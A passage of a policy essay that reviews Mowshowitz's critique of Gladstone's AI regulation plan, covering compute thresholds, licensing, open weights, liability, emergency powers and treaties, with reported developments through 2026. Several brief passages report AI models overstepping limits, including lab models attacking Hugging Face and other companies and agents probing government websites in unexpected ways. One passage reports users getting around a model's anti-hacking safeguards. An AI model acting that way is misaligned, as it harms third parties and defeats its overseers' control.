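The accounts differ on where the ceiling sits relative to GPT-4. In the chart that Mowshowitz describes, it is at 10^25 FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-4, but TIME places it "just above" the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. Harris endorsed TIME's sentence and didn't dispute the figures in the post. The two accounts could both be true only if Gladstone believed that GPT-4 had used less than 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI has never published the number. A ceiling just above GPT-4 would have frozen the frontier where it stood. Much of Mowshowitz's case against the number rests on the ceiling being below GPT-4, which would have meant going "actively backwards", as he put it.

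### Better algorithms

Other commenters thought instead that a fixed threshold would soon be too high. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold that blocks dangerous models today will allow them later. One commenter doubted that any government would ever lower a threshold once it was law, so he thought it would have to start well below what current methods need, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4, even if that looked ridiculous. Even then, he expected it to work for only a few years. Another added that a legal limit on compute would make saving compute a research priority, so compute would become a worse measure of ability even faster.

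This is the best defence anyone in the thread gave of Gladstone's low example threshold, and Gladstone had already made part of it. The 2023 survey says that once someone discovers a better algorithm, everyone else can use it at no extra cost. To deal with this, the plan would let the agency raise the thresholds if the best models prove safe and lower them if existing models turn out to have dangerous abilities. The commenter doubts whether the agency would ever lower them.

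Research since then mostly supports the objection. CNAS (2024), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security two days after Gladstone's report, projected that developers cut off from newer chips could still match frontier models after a delay of two to three years, provided that algorithmic improvements stayed widely available. DeepSeek's open-weight V3, released in December 2024, is an example. It beat the original GPT-4's score on MMLU, and DeepSeek's published figures imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's. Under Gladstone's example thresholds, V3 would have had to meet the Tier 3 rules but would have been below the ceiling.

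In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler favour such thresholds but likewise call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models are harmless and some small ones may not be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers may stay under a threshold by distilling a larger model, fine-tuning, or splitting a run across reporting boundaries, and that no existing rule includes an independent technical way to check developers' reports. To address distillation, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) proposes also counting the larger model's compute. This works when one company owns both models, but it is much harder when the larger model belongs to a competitor who never agreed to the copying.

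LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using compute only as a first filter, alongside tests of ability, periodic reviews, and a named body with the expertise to update the threshold. Gladstone's plan has rough versions of most of these. Mowshowitz responds to the deeper worry by preferring to design for cases where superintelligence needs much more compute. If it is coming very soon on roughly today's compute, and is catastrophic by default, he doesn't believe the world could bear the measures that would stop it. His choice is defensible, but his ceiling would give no protection in that case.

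### Allen's forecast and the law since 2023

Greg Allen told TIME that Washington was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz focused on that condition, replying that at least one such shock had already come before the government adopted its reporting threshold and that more would follow.

He was referring to the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the same figure as Gladstone's Tier 2. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The next month, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) wrote in *Defending Compute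 Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that they knew of no model that had crossed the 10^26 threshold.

The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last weeks, was also short-lived. The final rule used a figure of 10^26 training operations to decide which models' weights to control, and the Trump administration rescinded it (CNAS, 2025). According to a leaked draft described by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, technical experts across the government agreed that models trained on 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous uses, including weapons of mass destruction. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's choice of 10^26 for Tier 3.

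Two other thresholds have lasted longer:

- The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.
- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks.

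Neither law forbids a training run because of its size. The European law requires risk assessments at the same compute threshold where Gladstone's example ceiling would have made training a crime.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. Two of these set the limit at 10^27, Mowshowitz's lowest figure, and one sets it at 10^25. The strictest sets it at 10^24 and would begin regulating at 10^22 or at a cluster of 16 H100s. Mowshowitz had called Gladstone's Tier 2 the most aggressive of all, but it no longer is. Several of these proposals also limit computing speed or the compute used to refine a model after its main training, which a single compute total would not capture.

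So Allen's forecast has held for almost three years. He was less right about the status quo he was defending, since he expected Washington to keep its reporting thresholds and it dropped them within a year. Mowshowitz's point about shocks also has some merit. By August 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks and the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In March 2024 that would have sounded nearly as unlikely as a training ban. But a training ceiling is meant to prevent such models from existing, while blocking a release leaves the finished model inside the lab. The models that attacked Hugging Face that summer were still undergoing internal tests.

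### How large training runs have become

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about thirty such models by the start of 2027 and more than two hundred by 2030. For Gladstone's example ceiling the numbers are larger still. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

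Nobody outside the leading labs knows exactly how much compute went into their 2026 models. Public estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier has kept doubling every six months since then, as it had for years, the largest runs passed 10^27 early in 2026 and reached between 3 and 4 × 10^27 by December. This extrapolation would be too high if growth has slowed or labs have shifted spending towards running models. But it suggests that the lowest ceiling Mowshowitz thought realistic, about fifty times GPT-4's training compute, would already forbid the largest training runs.

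Training runs would then reach his more likely figure of 10^28 FLOP in the second half of 2027. In 2024, one commenter on the post estimated nearly the same date from Nvidia's expected chips and Meta's spending, and doubted that a limit could survive lobbying by companies with so much money at stake. Epoch AI has calculated that by 2030 the supply of chips could support a single run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 10 to 500 times his figure.

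## Licensing, published weights, liability and international control

Mowshowitz calls the thresholds a "price", and he judges the rest of the plan in much the same way, by what each measure would cost and whether anyone would agree to it. He doesn't grade the proposals formally, but his comments sort them roughly like this:

| His verdict | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Sound | AI Observatory, task force, government training, safety research, civil liability, the substance of the emergency powers, prison for defying an order to stop |
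| Sound but overpriced | Licensing and the interim safeguards, limits on publishing weights and research, the wider criminal penalties, a treaty built on the same thresholds |
| Unrealistic | Voluntary restraint in place of rules, a chip supply regime with no answer for China |

Despite the prices, he would take the whole package over doing nothing if other countries would join in.

### Licences to train and deploy

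FAISA would write the rules for frontier developers and issue their licences. Harris and colleagues want it to base the licence conditions on the same contingency plans used to set the compute thresholds. A company above the licensing threshold would need permission both to train a model and to deploy it, and would have to meet requirements on how it trains, monitors and secures the model.

Mowshowitz found these duties mostly reasonable, if the threshold is right. He thinks people who object to licensing as such are really objecting to any prior restraint, and want the law to regulate only outcomes. That approach works well enough only when a company can pay for the damage it causes.

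Staffing such an agency is harder than designing it. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz reviewed a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill would create an agency with almost the same name as FAISA. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. He worried about officials moving back and forth between the agency and the labs, but he also worried that this rule was too harsh. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have recently worked at a frontier lab.

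The Trump administration has since built something like a licensing system. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. However, the order describes this as voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

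Within a month, OpenAI was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". In July, sources told CNBC that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Gladstone's proposed licences, by contrast, would have come with written conditions.

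*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would put such powers into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
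- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In the original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the licences go to outside assessors, who review the largest developers.

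None of these is law. MONITOR would require approval before release, but Gladstone would also require it before training. SAFE comes closest to Gladstone's control over training because it would let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is the most obvious input.

Mowshowitz warned that interest groups would rework any careful draft, and the labs are now writing their own drafts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk. Anthropic proposed government testing modeled on aviation safety. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that a bill the company was circulating to lawmakers would arguably make a dangerous release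 harder to block than it is today.

### Publishing weights

Mowshowitz reads the plan as letting developers publish the weights of Tier 1 models but not Tier 3 models, with the cutoff somewhere in Tier 2. He agrees that the decision has to come before publication, because he thinks controls on how people distribute or use an open model "flat out do not work". He also agrees that a model's good record on its developer's servers is weak evidence that it would be safe once its weights are published, and adds that it is better evidence if a clearly stronger model is already open.

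The Harris brothers told TIME that they had looked hard for a way to avoid this recommendation. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world". They were persuaded because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and no one can take a release back. A developer that tests a model before publishing it tests the version with safeguards on, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them and will still have it if someone later discovers a more dangerous use.

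The law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed a similar argument from Anthropic in 2026 and found it sound in principle, because nobody can limit how often a model runs on someone else's hardware. But it noted that a rich lab can more easily afford to follow such rules than a small open-source team.

Greg Allen, the think-tank expert who doubted the training ban, had some sympathy with the worry but objected that American law does not apply abroad: "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" Mowshowitz similarly expected that Gladstone's example thresholds would cause AI development to move, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries.

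As it turned out, nobody had to move, because strong open-weight models were soon coming from China as well. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The gap has since narrowed. A major update to DeepSeek's R1 brought it back close to the best closed models, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. An American ban in 2024 would have stopped Meta from releasing Llama 3.1 and might have slowed developers who learned from it, but it would not have stopped DeepSeek. Allen's objection doesn't weaken the argument about irreversibility, but it means that a ban in one country can only delay the release of strong open-weight models.

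That same year, *Recommendations* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting weights yet or to rule it out for the future. It advised the government to watch for specific dangers, set a threshold for each, and keep the power to restrict future models. Mowshowitz took a similar position on the models of the day, but he wanted a legal limit in place before there was evidence of danger. In July 2025 the Trump administration went further and backed open-weight models in its AI plan, listed in the AGORA collection of AI policy documents as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

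NTIA's approach depends on what it calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. As that time shrinks, officials have less of it to notice the ability, judge it and act. NTIA also said that restrictions depend heavily on other countries agreeing to them. Gladstone's case for deciding early is stronger now than it was in 2024, but enforcing the decision looks harder.

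### Publishing research

Gladstone would also control the publication of some research that makes AI more capable. A published method that halves the compute needed for a GPT-4 equivalent also halves the breakout timeline. Gladstone points out that much of this work happens outside the big labs and gives three examples. FlashAttention speeds up a central calculation in language models by moving less data in memory. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences between answers. AutoGPT is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal over many steps.

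Mowshowitz sees why Gladstone wants the controls, but thinks "pushing this hard this far does not seem great". The examples support his view. FlashAttention is ordinary engineering that makes every model cheaper to run, including harmless ones, and a censor would have had to recognise its importance before anyone used it. Foreign researchers could publish the same idea a few months later. Gladstone conceded in TIME that blocking efficiency research might be unfeasible and might harm the American industry.

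### Liability and prison

The civil liability proposal would give developers a duty of care to prevent inadvertent harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's, safeguard model weights, and maintain security against unauthorised use. A duty of care ordinarily means that a company pays only if it was careless. Mowshowitz reads the proposal as strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. He also thinks the duty to safeguard weights amounts to a ban on publishing them, even for a developer willing to accept the liability.

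A developer could escape strict liability by choosing to enter Tier 3 and follow its rules. Mowshowitz thinks this option could replace very low compute thresholds. The developer usually knows more than the regulator about what its model can do. A developer that considers its model harmless can stay out of Tier 3 and pay for the harm if it is wrong.

Liability deters only a company that could pay for the damage. A start-up with $10 million loses at most $10 million, whether its model does $50 million of damage or $50 billion, so the worst outcomes hardly affect its decision. Mowshowitz notes that Gladstone doesn't consider compulsory insurance, an idea he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. Insurance would help with large losses, but not with a catastrophe that bankrupts the insurer too.

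The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which fits the attack on Hugging Face well. It seems to fit less well with the case Gladstone emphasised, in which a criminal deliberately uses a published model and the victims can't hold its maker responsible. Mowshowitz agreed that this gap in liability would matter once models became dangerous enough, but in March 2024 he thought they weren't yet.

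Given the stakes, Mowshowitz thinks it very reasonable to make it a felony to ignore a direct order to stop. He objects to vaguer offences such as breaching "the conditions" of a licence, which could cover anything from a concealed training run to a late form. He wants lawmakers to shorten the list of offences and define each one carefully.

### Stopping a company in an emergency

The emergency powers Gladstone proposes would let the government suspend a licence, order a company to switch off particular abilities or take precautions, and, at the extreme, impose a general moratorium. A company could sue for its economic losses if the order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz says the phrase "emergency powers" should always make people nervous, and he hates the framing. But he wants the government to be able to make a company stand down while everyone works out what is happening.

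In June 2026 the government did this without any such law. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The worry was that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. Two weeks later, officials let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again.

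The episode supports the substance of Mowshowitz's argument, since officials who believed they faced an emergency used whatever law was available. It also makes Gladstone's version look moderate, because a right to damages gives the government a reason to check its facts before acting. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic took a similar position, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

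Congress has also taken up the idea. Senator John Kennedy planned an AI "kill switch" bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators doubted any AI bill would advance. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

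### Preparing the government

The AI Observatory would monitor frontier development, study emergency preparedness and share information between agencies. Mowshowitz can think of only one reason to oppose it: a wish to keep the government too ignorant to intervene. He doesn't object to the task force either. In December 2026 a White House body with a similar role, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

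The plan to train officials also seems fine to Mowshowitz, but badly prioritised. Gladstone lists nearly everyone as a stakeholder and proposes to teach them more facts than people can absorb. There was a need for training. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models or respond to them effectively.

Gladstone divides safety research into work on public models, which everyone should see, work that needs access to the labs' private models, and classified work. Mowshowitz would fund all three, but he warns that government money could arrive too late and be too poorly targeted to help, and might even do some harm.

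### Restraint without a law

In the years before Congress acts, Gladstone wants the executive branch to impose interim safeguards resembling the permanent regime. It names four laws that might give the president the authority to do this, but admits they might not apply. One is the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Mowshowitz thought officials could probably persuade other labs to match the safety policies Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, and could resort to compulsion if needed for companies such as Meta.

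If the president can't impose rules, the Gladstone report suggests asking the labs and cloud providers to follow them voluntarily. Mowshowitz didn't expect the major labs to agree to a pause at 10^26 FLOP "without much stronger evidence that one is needed", or the cloud providers to cooperate.

The labs didn't pause at 10^26, and the race continued after xAI passed that line. The pauses came in 2026, after the labs' own models had attacked real companies. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success) on its latest deployment models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer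 while smaller ones continued. It did this partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because a coming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

On 25 September OpenAI announced another pause in training after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a moderate slowdown, which OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported.

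Mowshowitz had allowed for this, since his doubt applied only until much stronger evidence appeared. But the labs did more than his tone suggested they would, and OpenAI paused partly because of what a model might be able to do, before it had done any harm. The labs' measures are still far from Gladstone's fallback. Each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to resume, and OpenAI started training a more powerful model ten days after announcing its August pause. Outsiders couldn't check much of this. In *急踩刹车*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports that some users asked what evidence they would ever see, and that others suspected labs might start citing safety to explain away disappointing training runs.

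### A treaty, and why China would sign it

Gladstone ultimately wants a treaty that applies the American restrictions worldwide, with reporting by cloud providers and tracking built into the hardware. An International AI Agency would check compliance. Gladstone does not propose closer monitoring because that would push other countries to build their own chip supply chains, and Mowshowitz agrees with that decision. He calls the treaty the correct goal if the thresholds are right, but says low thresholds would make it harder to get other countries to agree.

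He thinks the plan for reaching the treaty lacks substance. Gladstone suggests that American diplomats brief heads of state, use existing forums and start an intergovernmental commission at the United Nations. He points out that a UN group was already meeting, and asks, "So, more summits, then?" But he endorses some advice on talking to national security officials, many of whom can take in only a concrete scenario, preferably one with a foreign enemy. He would use such scenarios with them, even though he thinks most of the danger comes from the AI systems themselves.

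Mowshowitz objects mainly to the proposal that the United States and its allies jointly control the chip supply chain. The proposal has some practical basis, since allies hold most of the important parts of that chain. But he sums it up as AI "for me (and my friends) but not for thee", and asks why China would sign. The plan includes no incentive for China to sign and no allied response if it refuses.

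If China stays out of an agreement, the allies could try to keep so far ahead that its choices don't matter. A strict training ceiling rules this out, because it holds back the countries that obey it while China catches up. Mowshowitz thinks the only other way is to cut China off from advanced chips completely and hope it can't make good ones itself, which "seems hard". A deal might offer China chips in return for inspections, or appeal to its own fear of losing control of AI, but Gladstone would have had to make that case, and Mowshowitz found no attempt to do so.

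The problem has since grown worse. In December 2026 Congress was questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, so even the existing export controls don't stop all the chips. The closer Chinese models come to the best American ones, the sooner American labs would lose their lead under a ceiling that only they obeyed.
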